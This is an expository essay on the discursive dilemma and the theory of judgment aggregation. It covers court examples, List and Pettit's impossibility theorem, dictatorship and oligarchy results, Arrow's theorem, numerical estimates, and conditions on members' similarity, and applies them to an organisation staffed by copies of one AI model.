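# The discursive dilemma: can a group of near-identical members hold consistent views and act as one agent?

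## How consistent members can make an inconsistent group

The discursive dilemma can arise when a group takes a majority vote on each of several logically linked questions. Each member's views may be consistent, yet the group's views can contradict one another. Lawyers noticed the problem in appeal courts. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists have since built a theory around it, called judgment aggregation, which studies how a group can turn its members' yes-or-no views into views of its own.

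The standard example is a court of three judges hearing a claim for breach of contract. The law makes the defendant liable if there was a valid contract and the defendant's conduct breached it. If either condition fails, the defendant owes nothing. The judges vote like this:

| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | yes | no | no |
| Judge B | no | yes | no |
| Judge C | yes | yes | yes |
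| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Judge A thinks the contract was valid but sees no breach, and so finds no liability. Judge B thinks the defendant's conduct would have breached a contract, but finds no liability because there was no valid contract. Judge C finds both a valid contract and a breach, and so finds the defendant liable. Each judge applies the law correctly and is consistent. But a majority holds that the contract was valid (A and C), a majority holds that there was a breach (B and C), and a majority holds that the defendant is not liable (A and B). Together, these majority views contradict the rule, which all three judges accept, that anyone who breaches a valid contract is liable.

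A different pair of judges supports each answer. Only C belongs to both majorities on the reasons, and C alone cannot decide the verdict. The same thing can happen in larger groups. Dietrich (2012), in *Judgment Aggregation and the Discursive Dilemma*, splits a whole population into three equal camps and gets the same result on immigration policy. One majority finds multiculturalism desirable, another agrees that if it is desirable then the state should promote immigration, and a third opposes promoting immigration.

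### From courts to any group that gives reasons

The problem came out of legal theory. Kornhauser and Sager (1986), in *Unpacking the Court*, observed that theories of adjudication described a judge deciding alone, while appeal judges almost always sit in panels. They asked whether a panel of judges with orderly views would produce an orderly body of law. They argued that such a panel will be consistent, meaning that it decides like cases alike, because the vote stays the same if no judge changes position. But its decisions may still lack coherence, meaning that no unified set of principles lies behind them. In their example, three judges with different theories of free speech rule on bans on misleading advertisements, on leaflets in public places and on corporate participation in referendum campaigns. The court upholds the advertising ban and strikes down the other two, a combination that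 no judge favours.

Later writers use "consistent" more strictly, for views that could all be true together. The contract court's views fail that test, even if it would always decide the same case the same way.

The contract case comes from Kornhauser and Sager's *The One and the Many* (1993), which gave the name "doctrinal paradox" to a conflict between two ways of counting the judges' votes. If the judges vote directly on liability, the defendant wins. If they vote separately on whether there was a contract and whether it was breached, and liability is then decided by applying the law to those results, the defendant loses. *The Many as One* (Kornhauser and Sager 2004) points out that the two methods give the same verdict in most cases. For cases where they differ, the 1993 paper recommends that the judges hold a "metavote" on which method to use, after discussing such things as whether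 the outcome or the rationale matters more and how serious the consequences are.

The conflict also arises when any one of several reasons would be enough for a conclusion. Suppose the law requires a retrial if the first court heard inadmissible evidence or if the police forced a confession. One judge accepts only the evidence complaint, another accepts only the confession complaint, and the third accepts neither. Two of the three judges therefore want a retrial, although a majority rejects each ground for it. Real courts have come close to this. Cohen's *The Precedent-Based Voting Paradox* treats two US Supreme Court decisions, *Eastern Enterprises v. Apfel* and *Kassel v. Consolidated Freightways Corp.*, as voting paradoxes. In *Apfel*, five justices voted to strike down a law as it applied to one company. Four of them found an unconstitutional taking of property, while the fifth rejected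 that argument and relied on due process. The four dissenters rejected both arguments, so the company won even though five justices had rejected its takings argument and only one had accepted its due process argument.

The philosopher Philip Pettit saw that the problem does not depend on law. In *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma* (2001), he called it "discursive" because it can arise in any group that makes judgments on the basis of reasons. He replaced "paradox" with "dilemma" because the group faces a hard choice rather than a paradox in the strict sense. It can follow its members' votes on every question and risk contradicting itself, or it can keep its views consistent and overrule its members on some question.

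*Groups with Minds of Their Own* (Pettit 2003) describes a company whose employee-owners must decide whether to give up a pay rise to fund protection against electrocution. They agree to do so if the danger is serious, the measure would be effective and they can bear the loss of pay. Each of the three employees rejects a different condition, so every condition passes by two votes to one, but all three employees vote against the purchase. If the company reasons from its majority views on the conditions, it will therefore buy something that all its owners voted against.

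Pettit and Christian List, also a philosopher, then treated the problem formally. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2002) proved that no voting rule that meets a few modest conditions can avoid it, so it is not limited to majority voting. To prove this, they had to change the question slightly. Kornhauser and Sager had asked which of two voting methods a court should use, which requires somebody to separate reasons from verdicts. Mongin (2018), in *Judgment Aggregation*, explains that the newer theory drops this separation, treats all statements alike, and examines when the whole collection that a group accepts becomes contradictory. Mongin grants that this may be a questionable simplification for courts, where the law does put the reasons first. For a general theory it is a clear gain, because many groups would struggle to say which of their views are the premises.

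### The terms of the theory

A proposition is a statement that someone can accept or reject, such as "there was a valid contract". The agenda is the set of propositions on which the group must take a view, together with their negations. The court's agenda contains eight propositions: that the contract was valid, that the defendant breached it, that the defendant is liable, that the defendant is liable exactly when the contract was valid and breached, and the negations of these four.

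A judgment set is all the propositions on the agenda that a member, or the group, accepts. Judge A's contains "valid", "no breach", "not liable" and the legal rule. It is complete because A accepts either each proposition or its negation, and consistent because everything in it could be true together. List and Pettit also require members to accept whatever follows from what they already accept. Anyone whose judgment set is complete and consistent automatically meets this requirement, because they must accept either the consequence or its negation, and accepting the negation would contradict their other judgments.

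Given the legal rule, a judge can answer the other three questions in only four consistent ways. The judge can say yes to all three, or can find no liability because there was a valid contract but no breach, a breach but no valid contract, or neither. The majority's answer in the table (yes, yes, no) is not one of these, so no rational judge sitting alone could have given it.

A profile is the list of the members' judgment sets, here those of A, B and C. An aggregation rule turns each possible profile into one judgment set for the group. The bottom row of the table uses proposition-by-proposition majority voting, in which the court accepts each proposition that more than half of the judges accept. Letting judge A decide everything would also be an aggregation rule, and a consistent one, but it would ignore the other two judges. Collective rationality means that the group's judgment set is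 both consistent and complete.

### Why a group needs consistent views

A crowd on a pavement can hold inconsistent views indefinitely without consequence, but the court must either order the defendant to pay or decline to, and then write an opinion. If the court finds that the contract was valid and that the defendant breached it, but that no money is due, the plaintiff will not know what to appeal against.

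Pettit's argument covers every group that pursues a purpose, including political parties, trade unions and business corporations. Such a group has to form judgments about its opportunities and the best means to its ends, and then act on them. If the judgments conflict, the resulting actions cannot all advance the same purpose, and the group cannot present them as doing so. It then loses its hold on its members and the respect of outsiders. Pettit allows that a group may occasionally live with a contradiction, openly or covertly, but denies that it could do so as a general practice and remain an effective or credible agent.

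Other people also need principles they can hold the group to. List and Pettit give the examples of promotions committees, trusts bound by a trustee's instructions, corporations that must follow policies their shareholders endorsed, and governments tied to a party programme. Each has to show someone that its decision follows from principles it has accepted. Dietrich reports a further reason that applies to states. According to republican political theory, citizens can contest what a government does only if it acts on reasons and makes them public.

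Kornhauser and Sager are less sure that groups in general owe anyone the coherence expected of a single person. For example, three friends are choosing between a bistro and a rib restaurant. Patricia prefers the bistro's food and Lisa prefers the rib restaurant's. Jane agrees with Lisa about the food but votes for the bistro because it is round the corner. A majority thinks food quality should decide, and a majority thinks the rib restaurant has better food, so voting on the reasons would select the rib restaurant, while a plain vote selects the bistro. This is the same pattern as in the court, but here it doesn't matter, because the friends owe no one an account of their choice and a majority vote treats them as equals. The objection succeeds for the restaurant, but Pettit's argument covers only groups that must act on their reasons again later or defend them to somebody.

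A group that does meet the demand may qualify as a group agent, which forms its own beliefs and goals and acts on them in a reasonably consistent way. A belief can be the group's own even if most members do not hold it. If the contract court lets the votes on the reasons decide the verdict, for example, it finds the defendant liable although two of its three judges disagree. If it leaves the bottom row of the table as it stands, it has no single view to act on.

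### Judgments, preferences and degrees of confidence

People choosing a restaurant together contribute preferences, while judges on a court contribute judgments that can be right or wrong. Kornhauser and Sager made this distinction in 1986. "I prefer meat" and "I prefer fish" do not conflict, so neither speaker has reason to reconsider on hearing the other. "Meat is healthier" and "fish is healthier" do conflict, so at least one speaker is wrong and both have reason to check. Similarly, a parent who lets three children vote between the cinema and miniature golf wants to know what they like, while the organisers of a horse race who ask three stewards whether one jockey cut off another want to know what happened.

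Combining preferences means turning members' rankings of options into one ranking or choice. It has well-known difficulties, chiefly the economist Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem. As Dietrich explains, a ranking amounts to a set of judgments of the form "x is better than y", so the theory of judgment aggregation covers rankings as a special case. But a disagreement among stewards, unlike a difference in preferences, is evidence that somebody has made a mistake.

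Much of the dilemma comes from rounding degrees of confidence into judgments. A judgment, in List and Pettit's sense, is either yes or no, so a judge who is 51 per cent sure of a breach and one who is 99 per cent sure may cast the same vote. Suppose judge A puts the chance of a valid contract at 90 per cent and of a breach at 40 per cent, judge B puts them at 40 and 90, and judge C puts both at 80. If each treats the two questions as independent, their chances of liability are 36, 36 and 64 per cent. They vote exactly as in the table if each says yes to whatever is more likely than not. If the court averages their numbers instead, it is 70 per cent confident of a valid contract, 70 per cent confident of a breach and about 45 per cent confident of liability. One sensible person could hold all three opinions at once. The contradiction appears when the court converts them into findings, as it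 eventually must.

### What "identical members" can mean

The inconsistency in the contract table arises from disagreement among members, so making members more similar can help avoid it, but how much it helps depends on what they have in common. The theory covers only which propositions each member accepts, not how the member came to accept them, so the distinctions that follow extend it.

Members have the same judgments when they reach the same conclusions, as when all three judges find a valid contract, no breach and no liability. They judge the same way when they would reach the same conclusions from the same evidence. Two such judges can still disagree if one has read the signed contract and the other has seen only the delivery records. Members have the same odds when they draw their conclusions from the same probability distribution. For example, each judge might have a 70 per cent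 chance of finding a breach on a given file, and on a particular day two find a breach and the third does not.

Judges who make the same judgments cannot produce the table, because the majority view is the view they all share. Members who are alike in other ways can still disagree, and these other kinds of likeness are the most natural in software. An instance of an AI model is one running copy of it, with its own input and output. Two instances share everything the model learned in training, but they may be working from different documents, and language models commonly pick their words partly at random.

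Suppose an organisation fills its posts with instances of one model, which vote or report on linked questions as judges and employees do. Will the organisation hold consistent views that it can act on and answer for? If so, will that be because its members are alike, or because of how it combines their conclusions?

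## Find the linked questions, and see why no voting rule is safe

Whether an organisation's votes can contradict each other depends first on what it votes about. The first step is therefore to list the questions on its agenda, along with the rules, definitions and limits that connect the answers. The next is to find combinations of answers that cannot all be right, and to remove from each any answer the contradiction doesn't need. The result is a minimally inconsistent set, a group of propositions that cannot all be true together but can be if any one of them is removed.

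If none of these sets has more than two propositions, a majority vote on each question never produces a contradiction, however much the members disagree. If any set has three or more, the majority can contradict itself even when every member is consistent. List (2009) sets out this test in *The theory of judgment aggregation*, and *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* (2014) proves that the condition is both necessary and sufficient.

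### A safe agenda and an unsafe one

Suppose a team of three votes on whether its product will be ready by March, by June and by September. Some combinations of answers are impossible, such as "ready by March" with "not ready by June", and every impossible combination contains two answers that contradict each other. If one member expects the product in February, another in May and the third in August, the majority view is that it will not be ready by March but will be ready by June and by September, which is consistent.

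This result was guaranteed. Any two majorities of the same group share at least one member, because more than half plus more than half is more than the whole. That member accepts both propositions and is consistent, so the two propositions are compatible. Every contradiction on this agenda includes two propositions that contradict each other, so the majority's views are always consistent, even in a group of a thousand members who disagree on every question.

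Three majorities may have no member in common. List's example is a government that must judge three statements: it can afford a budget deficit; if it can afford one, it should spend more on health care; and it should spend more on health care.

| | Can afford a deficit | If so, should spend more on health | Should spend more on health |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third of members | yes | yes | yes |
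| One third of members | yes | no | no |
| One third of members | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

The minimally inconsistent set consists of the first statement, the second, and the denial of the third. Any two of them can be true together. The table follows a general recipe that works on every unsafe agenda. The recipe picks three propositions from the set and splits the group into three camps of roughly equal size. Each camp rejects a different one of the three and accepts everything else in the set. Each camp is consistent, because the set is no longer contradictory once any one proposition is dropped. Yet about two thirds of the group supports each of the three propositions, and everybody supports the rest. The recipe works for a group of three and for any group of five or more. A group of four avoids the contradiction when the set has exactly three propositions, because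 one camp must have two members and their votes produce a tie, but a set of four propositions can still cause one.

In practice, linked questions can be found wherever one answer depends on two or more others, as in legal tests, eligibility criteria and budgets. Suppose three projects cost 40 each and the organisation has 100 to spend, enough for any two. If each of three members backs a different pair, every project wins by two votes to one and the organisation has committed itself to spending 120. Checking every combination of questions and answers soon becomes impractical. Each question can be answered yes, answered no or left out, so twenty questions give 3²⁰ combinations, about 3.5 billion. It is quicker to start from the rules that connect the questions.

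### The theorem of List and Pettit

List and Pettit's 2002 theorem shows that a whole class of alternative voting rules, such as a two-thirds threshold, cannot make an organisation's unsafe agenda safe.

Suppose n mechanics inspect a car, with n at least 2. Let p be "the brakes are faulty" and q be "the steering is faulty". The mechanics must also judge p ∧ q, "both are faulty". The agenda contains these three propositions and their negations, ¬p, ¬q and ¬(p ∧ q). Let Jᵢ be the judgment set of mechanic i, D the collection of all consistent and complete judgment sets on the agenda, and F the aggregation rule. List states the theorem with four conditions on F.

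| Condition | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Universal domain | The rule gives an answer for every possible profile of consistent and complete judgment sets. | The domain of F is Dⁿ. |
| Collective rationality | The group's own judgment set is always consistent and complete. | F(J₁, …, Jₙ) ∈ D for every profile. |
| Anonymity | Swapping the members around, with the same votes, changes nothing. | F(J₁, …, Jₙ) = F(J_σ(1), …, J_σ(n)) for every reordering σ of the members. |
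| Systematicity | The group's view of a proposition depends only on which members accept that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition. | There is a single function f such that, for every proposition r and every profile, r ∈ F(J₁, …, Jₙ) exactly when f(v₁(r), …, vₙ(r)) = 1. Here vᵢ(r) is 1 if r ∈ Jᵢ and 0 if not. |

List and Pettit proved that no aggregation rule meets all four conditions on an agenda that contains p, q, p ∧ q and their negations. The result also holds with "or" or "if … then" in place of "and".

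By systematicity, the group's view of a proposition depends only on which members support it, and by anonymity, only the number of those members matters. So if two propositions have the same number of supporters, the group must accept both or reject both.

Suppose the number of members, n, is even. Half the members accept p, q and p ∧ q, and the other half reject all three. Then p ∧ q has n/2 supporters, and so does ¬(p ∧ q). Collective rationality fails whether the group accepts both, which is a contradiction, or rejects both, which leaves its judgment set incomplete.

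Suppose n is odd, and at least 3. Let (n − 1)/2 members accept both p and q, let one accept only p, let one accept only q, and let the remaining (n − 3)/2 accept neither. With seven mechanics this gives:

| | p | q | p ∧ q | ¬(p ∧ q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 members | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 1 member | yes | no | no | yes |
| 1 member | no | yes | no | yes |
| 2 members | no | no | no | yes |
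| Supporters | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

In general, p, q and ¬(p ∧ q) each have (n + 1)/2 supporters, so the group must treat all three alike. If it accepts them, it holds that the brakes are faulty, the steering is faulty, and they are not both faulty. If it rejects them, it must accept the opposite of each, by completeness, and so holds that the brakes are sound, the steering is sound, and both are faulty. Both outcomes are contradictions, so no such rule exists.

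This argument applies to any rule that turns a head count into a verdict, including majority voting, a two-thirds threshold, and a rule that lets minorities win. The case of an even number of members is less interesting than the odd case because majority voting already breaks down on ties, and List and Pettit stress that the theorem does not depend on ties.

Some of the four conditions are easier to give up than others. List and Pettit regard universal domain as scarcely contestable, but concede that systematicity is demanding because it forbids the group to treat a premise differently from a conclusion. For an organisation of AI copies, universal domain is more open to question. List and Pettit had human groups in mind, but their proof applies to any members, provided that the profile that makes the group inconsistent can arise. That profile needs one member who finds only the brakes faulty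 and another who finds only the steering faulty, a split that members with the same judgments cannot produce.

### What remains when votes need not be equal

Many organisations would drop anonymity, since they already give some members more weight than others. According to List, Marc Pauly and Martin van Hees showed in 2006 that if a group drops anonymity but keeps the other three conditions and the same agendas, the only rules left are dictatorships, in which the group always adopts the judgment set of one fixed member. Giving the chair a casting vote or weighting members' votes therefore doesn't help unless one member's vote settles everything.

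The reason is easier to see if the rule also satisfies monotonicity, meaning that extra support for a proposition never causes the group to drop it. A set of members is a winning coalition if the group accepts whatever they, and only they, accept. Systematicity implies that a coalition that wins on one proposition wins on all of them, and monotonicity implies that it still wins if more members join.

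Let C and E be any two winning coalitions, and let a, b and c be three propositions from one minimally inconsistent set. Suppose that members of both coalitions accept everything in the set except c, members of C but not E accept everything except b, and everyone else accepts everything except a. The supporters of a are exactly C, so the group accepts a. The supporters of b include all of E, so the group accepts b. Everybody accepts the rest of the set, so the group does too, and it must reject c to stay consistent. Only members of both C and E reject c, so the overlap of any two winning coalitions is itself a winning coalition.

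Repeating this step shrinks the winning coalitions until only the overlap of all of them is left. The overlap cannot be empty, because if a proposition could pass with no support, the group would accept everything, including contradictions. A member of the overlap belongs to every winning coalition, so any coalition without that member loses. Any coalition with that member wins, since otherwise its opponents would win without the member. The group therefore always agrees with that one person.

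In the contract court, judges A and C supported one finding, and judges B and C supported the other. If any two judges are enough, the court must accept both findings. To be consistent, it must also accept the verdict that follows from them, which only C supports. C would then overrule A and B, which contradicts the assumption that any two judges are enough.

Later work established exactly which agendas force this outcome. The economists Klaus Nehring and Clemens Puppe began it, and two teams extended it at about the same time, Dietrich and List (2005) in *Arrow's theorem in judgment aggregation* and Dokow and Holzman (2010) in *Aggregation of binary evaluations*. Of the four main results, two keep systematicity and two replace it with weaker demands. Independence keeps the part of systematicity that makes the group's view of a proposition depend only on members' views of that proposition,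 but it lets the threshold differ between propositions. Unanimity preservation requires the group to adopt any judgment set that all members hold. All four results, which List gathers in a table, assume universal domain and collective rationality.

| Agenda | Further conditions on the rule | Rules that remain | Result due to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a minimally inconsistent set of three or more | Systematicity, monotonicity | Dictatorships | Nehring and Puppe |
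| The same, and even-number-negatable | Systematicity | Dictatorships and inverse dictatorships | Dietrich and List |
| Totally blocked | Independence, monotonicity, unanimity preservation | Dictatorships | Nehring and Puppe |
| Totally blocked and even-number-negatable | Independence, unanimity preservation | Dictatorships | Dokow and Holzman |

For groups of three or more, the converse of each line also holds. If the agenda lacks the property, some other rule meets the conditions. An inverse dictatorship, which always adopts the opposite of one member's views, is inconsistent on most agendas. For example, if the mechanic whose views are inverted finds only the brakes faulty, the group concludes that the brakes are sound and that both parts are faulty.

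An agenda is even-number-negatable if it has a minimally inconsistent set that becomes consistent when an even number of its propositions are replaced by their negations. Nearly every agenda qualifies, except those that need no connective beyond "not" and "if and only if". Suppose three members judge whether one lamp is on, whether a second lamp is on, and whether the two match. One member says both are on and so they match, another says only the first is on, and the last says only the second is on. Majorities hold that each lamp is on and that the two do not match, which is inconsistent. A parity rule, under which the group accepts whatever an odd number of members accept, concludes that both lamps are off and that they match. This rule is always consistent on this agenda, but nobody would want to use it, since the group denies that the first lamp is on because two members say it is. Dokow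 and Holzman prove that where parity rules work on a totally blocked agenda, they are the only alternative to dictatorship.

Total blockedness matters more. An agenda is totally blocked if a chain of inferences leads from any proposition on it to any other, where each step may use further agenda propositions as assumptions. The mechanics' agenda fails this test. Given that the steering is faulty, "the brakes are faulty" leads to "both are faulty", and "not both" leads to "the brakes are sound". But no chain leads from a finding of no fault to a finding of fault. Dokow and Holzman point out that the usual discursive-dilemma examples with two premises and one conclusion all fail it too, and therefore have a solution if systematicity is weakened to independence.

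The mechanics can stay consistent by giving each member a veto. The group finds a part faulty only if every mechanic does, and otherwise declares it sound. It concludes that both parts are faulty exactly when every mechanic thinks so, which is exactly when they all find the brakes faulty and all find the steering faulty, so its judgments are always consistent. But a single doubter can clear a dangerous car. All the independent, unanimity-preserving rules for this agenda have the same form, except that the veto may belong to only some of the members. These rules are called oligarchies.

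The veto rule stops working when the agenda grows by one question. Suppose the mechanics must also judge whether the car needs repair, which it does if either part is faulty. One finds only the brakes faulty and the other finds only the steering faulty. Under the veto rule the group declares both parts sound. But both mechanics say that the car needs repair, so the group must say so too, which contradicts its judgments about the parts. The enlarged agenda is totally blocked, and Dokow and Holzman use this combination of "and" and "or" to show how little it takes to leave only dictatorship.

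Voting on the rule that connects the questions can have the same effect. Mongin compares a court that takes the law of contract for granted with one whose judges also vote on what the law is. The agenda is totally blocked only in the second court. Suppose the mechanics also vote on the policy "scrap the car exactly when both parts are faulty". One accepts the policy, finds no faults and would not scrap the car. Another finds both faults but rejects the policy, and would not scrap the car either. If each mechanic has a veto on every question, the group finds no faults, does not scrap the car and rejects the policy. But not scrapping a car with no faults fits the policy, so in standard logic the group has contradicted itself. An organisation that settles its rulebook separately, before members judge cases, has more options than one that reopens the rulebook in every vote.

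For the agenda p, q, p ∧ q, *Approximate Judgement Aggregation* (2010) gives a lower limit on how often a voting rule must fail unless it is close to an oligarchy. The limit shrinks in inverse proportion to the square of the number of voters, so for a large group it doesn't rule out a rule that fails only rarely. It also doesn't determine how often a particular group will meet a profile that breaks its rule, which depends on how its members' judgments vary.

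The impossibility results are secure, and researchers are still extending them. Filmus (2025), in *Aggregation of evaluations without unanimity*, works out what happens when the group need not follow even a unanimous vote, and has checked the main results in the proof assistant Lean. *Arrow-Type Impossibility for Genuinely Modal Judgments* (2026) applies the agenda conditions to modal statements, which are about what must or might be the case.

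### Rankings are linked judgments too

Even an organisation that only ranks options, such as suppliers or job candidates, has linked questions once there are three options. In the eighteenth century Condorcet found that majorities can prefer x to y, y to z, and z to x. List and Pettit show that this cycle is a discursive dilemma if each ranking is read as a set of judgments about which option in each pair is better.

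| | x better than y | y better than z | x better than z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member who ranks x, y, z | yes | yes | yes |
| Member who ranks y, z, x | no | yes | no |
| Member who ranks z, x, y | yes | no | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Six of the eight ways to answer the three questions correspond to a ranking. The other two, yes-yes-no and no-no-yes, form cycles, and the majority's answers are one of these two. The minimally inconsistent set is "x is better than y", "y is better than z" and "z is better than x".

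Arrow's 1951 theorem shows that the trouble goes beyond majority voting. It covers rules that turn members' rankings of three or more options into a group ranking. If such a rule accepts every combination of rankings, follows the members when they all prefer one option to another, and decides between any two options only by how members rank those two, then it is a dictatorship.

These conditions match those of judgment aggregation one for one. "Looking only at those two options" is independence, and following an agreed preference is unanimity preservation. Dietrich and List could therefore derive Arrow's theorem, for rankings without ties, from their own result about judgments. They only had to show that the ranking agenda has the right links, which it does because each comparison leads to the others. If y is better than z, then "x is better than y" implies "x is better than z". If y is better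 than x, then "x is better than z" implies "y is better than z". A veto rule has no safe default like "no fault" here, because denying that x is better than y means asserting that y is better than x.

It is harder to turn a discursive dilemma into a voting cycle than the reverse. A judge's votes show which set of findings the judge thinks correct, but not how the judge would rank the other sets. List and Pettit use this to show that the dilemma can occur without a cycle. Suppose each judge in the contract court ranks the four possible pairs of answers on validity and breach. The rankings can be such that "no contract, but a breach" beats each of the other three pairs in a head-to-head majority vote. There is then no cycle, although the votes on the separate questions still produce the dilemma.

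List and Pettit also conclude that neither their 2002 theorem nor Arrow's is a simple consequence of the other. Their theorem requires equal votes and the same treatment of every proposition, which are stronger conditions than Arrow's, but it doesn't need his assumption that the group follows unanimous preferences. Kretz and Puppe (2025) rework Arrow's problem by replacing rankings with judgments about which options are acceptable from each possible menu. If the group's choices must be fully consistent from menu to menu, only dictatorships are possible. With weaker consistency, oligarchies become possible, much as they did for the mechanics.

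### From yes-or-no questions to quantities

Organisations also estimate numbers, and settling on a figure in the middle does not avoid the dilemma, as Dietrich and List (2026) show in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*. In their example, three experts forecast a country's productivity per worker, its number of workers and its GDP. All three agree that GDP equals productivity per worker times the number of workers.

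| | Productivity (thousand euros per worker) | Employment (million workers) | GDP (billion euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 116 | 25 | 2,900 |
| Expert 2 | 87 | 39 | 3,393 |
| Expert 3 | 106 | 26 | 2,756 |
| Median | 106 | 26 | 2,900 |
| Average | 103 | 30 | about 3,016 |

Each expert's figures multiply correctly, but the medians do not. The median productivity of 106 thousand times the median employment of 26 million is 2,756 billion, which is 144 billion less than the median GDP. This happens because the median productivity and employment figures both come from Expert 3, while the median GDP figure comes from Expert 1. The averages don't multiply correctly either. Their product, 103 thousand times 30 million, is 3,090 billion, which differs from the average GDP because the expert with the highest employment figure has the lowest productivity figure.

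The agenda test also applies to estimation problems, with one change of wording. Dietrich and List call an estimation problem non-simple if it has a set of more than two values that cannot all be correct, although the rest could be if any one were dropped. Productivity of 106 thousand, employment of 26 million and GDP of 2,900 billion form such a set. Many problems in which one quantity depends on two or more others will also contain one.

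Their Theorem 1 states that for a non-simple problem no aggregation rule meets six conditions together. Three are familiar: the rule must handle every profile of consistent estimates, produce consistent estimates itself, and treat members equally. The others are these:

- Issuewise independence: the group's figure for GDP depends only on the members' figures for GDP, and likewise for every other quantity.
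- Pairwise neutrality: if the group divides into two camps, each with its own full set of estimates, and one camp prevails, then it would also have prevailed if the camps had swapped estimates.
- Reinforcement monotonicity: if a member gives up his or her own estimates and adopts the group's, the group's estimates stay the same.

Medians satisfy every condition on this list except consistency. Averages fail on consistency in the GDP example and also on reinforcement monotonicity. If half the members say 10 and half say 20, the average is 15, and when one of those who said 10 moves to 15, the average rises. When a total is the sum of its parts, though, the average total is the sum of the average parts. Averaging therefore always gives consistent figures for a budget with no other constraints, and violates only the reinforcement monotonicity condition. An organisation willing to drop that condition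 can average its budget forecasts, but averaging forecasts that multiply can give inconsistent figures.

Dietrich and List regard independence and reinforcement monotonicity as the most contestable of the six conditions. Independence, for example, requires a group's GDP forecast to ignore what the experts think about employment, which seems hard to justify. Dietrich and List defend both conditions by arguing that a rule must satisfy them if members are never to gain by misreporting. Under averaging, an expert who thinks the others' figures are too low can pull the result up by exaggerating. Under the median this does not work, because raising a figure that is already above the median does not change the result. A group whose members report honestly has less reason to insist on either condition.

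## Work out how alike the members must be

List and Pettit's impossibility theorem assumes universal domain, meaning that any combination of individually consistent views can occur among the members. Members who resemble each other may never produce the combinations that lead to inconsistent majority views. If they never do, majority voting is safe for them, even on an unsafe agenda. Anyone judging or designing such a group therefore needs to know which combinations its members can produce.

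The contract court is a convenient test case because its judges can hold only four views: that there was a valid contract and a breach, only a valid contract, only a breach, or neither. In the standard example, each of the first three views has one supporter.

### Kinds of agreement that are enough

Unanimity is the strictest kind of likeness, and majority voting can give consistent results without it. If 51 of 101 members agree on everything, each of their judgments has a majority, whatever the other 50 think.

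Members can disagree far more widely if they disagree along a single line. List calls a profile unidimensionally aligned if the members can stand in a row so that, for every proposition, those who accept it are all to the left or all to the right of those who reject it. Here five ministers judge the three statements about health spending:

| | Can afford a deficit | If so, should spend more on health | Should spend more on health |
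|---|---|---|---|
| Minister 1 | yes | no | no |
| Minister 2 | no | yes | no |
| Minister 3 | no | yes | no |
| Minister 4 | no | yes | yes |
| Minister 5 | no | yes | yes |
| Majority | no | yes | no |

The majority's answers are those of Minister 3, who stands in the middle. If a majority accepts a proposition, its supporters form a block that starts at one end of the row and covers more than half of it, which includes the middle member. Conversely, if the middle member accepts a proposition, so does everyone on one side of that member, and together they form a majority. The group therefore adopts the middle member's whole judgment set, which is consistent. With an even number of members, the group adopts whatever the two middle members agree on, which is consistent but may leave some questions open.

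The contract judges cannot form such a row. Only Judge A denies a breach, only Judge B denies the contract, and only Judge C finds liability. A judge who is alone on a question has to stand at one end of the row, so the three judges would need three ends.

Aligned members need not agree on any answer. Dietrich and List (2010), in *Majority voting on restricted domains*, say they share a "meta-agreement" on the dimension along which they differ. In one of their examples, people towards the political left accept growth in government spending and people towards the right favour more defence spending. The members' order may also change with the topic, since somebody can be left-wing on social questions and right-wing on economic ones. Majority voting stays consistent as long as the members can be lined up separately for each minimally inconsistent set of propositions.

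Copies of one AI model could be aligned if they weigh the evidence alike and differ only in how much proof they demand, though this is an inference from the theory and not a result in the literature. Suppose several copies read the same file and all find the evidence for a contract stronger than the evidence for a breach. The most lenient copies accept both findings, stricter ones accept only the contract, and the strictest accept neither. The copies can then be ordered from lenient to strict, and the majority's judgments match those of the middle copy. This ordering breaks down if one copy is strict about contracts and another is strict about breaches.

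Estimates have a similar safe case. In their 2026 paper, Dietrich and List call a profile comonotonic if, for any two members, one gives figures at least as high as the other's on every quantity. Suppose three experts put productivity at 100, 106 and 116 thousand euros per worker and employment at 25, 26 and 30 million workers, respectively. Their GDP figures are then 2,500, 2,756 and 3,480 billion euros. All three medians come from the second expert, so median productivity times median employment equals median GDP. The experts in the earlier GDP example could not be ordered in this way.

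Value restriction is looser than alignment. A profile is value-restricted if every minimally inconsistent set contains two propositions that no member accepts together. A group that votes by majority then can't accept the whole set, because each of those two propositions would need a majority, and any two majorities share at least one member, who would have to accept both.

In the contract court the set is "valid contract", "breach" and "not liable". A judge who finds a valid contract and a breach accepts the first two, a judge who finds only the contract accepts the first and the last, and a judge who finds only the breach accepts the last two. Value restriction therefore holds whenever at least one of these three views has no supporters. For example, if every judge finds a valid contract, a hundred judges can divide in any proportions over the breach and value restriction still holds.

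The loosest condition is both necessary and sufficient: in every minimally inconsistent set, at least one proposition must fail to win a majority. This comes close to restating what a consistent majority is, but it turns the problem into arithmetic. Let a, b, c and d be the numbers of judges who find both conditions, only the contract, only the breach, and neither, and let n be the total. List (2002), in *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies*, shows that the court contradicts itself exactly when

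a + b > n/2, a + c > n/2 and a < n/2.

The first two inequalities amount to a − d > |b − c|. So the court's majority views are inconsistent when the judges who find both conditions outnumber those who find neither by more than the difference in size between the two split camps, but make up less than half the court. A court of 100 judges divided 40, 25, 25 and 10 is inconsistent, because 65 find a contract, 65 find a breach and only 40 find liability. A court divided 90, 5, 5 and 0 is consistent, although it isn't value-restricted.

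This last condition depends on how the members actually vote, so a designer can only estimate beforehand whether it will hold. Designers can sometimes tell in advance whether alignment and value restriction will hold, for example when every member must accept a signed document as valid.

A group that meets one of these conditions has little reason to look for a rule other than majority voting. Dietrich and List's 2010 paper proves that only majority voting can be consistent, treat members equally and give acceptance no advantage over rejection. The result holds on almost any agenda, as long as the allowed profiles include those in which members judge one proposition and abstain on the rest.

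### Copies that judge alike but read different files

If all members hold the same judgments, any rule that preserves unanimity returns those judgments, so the dilemma never appears. The group's views will be consistent, though they may be wrong.

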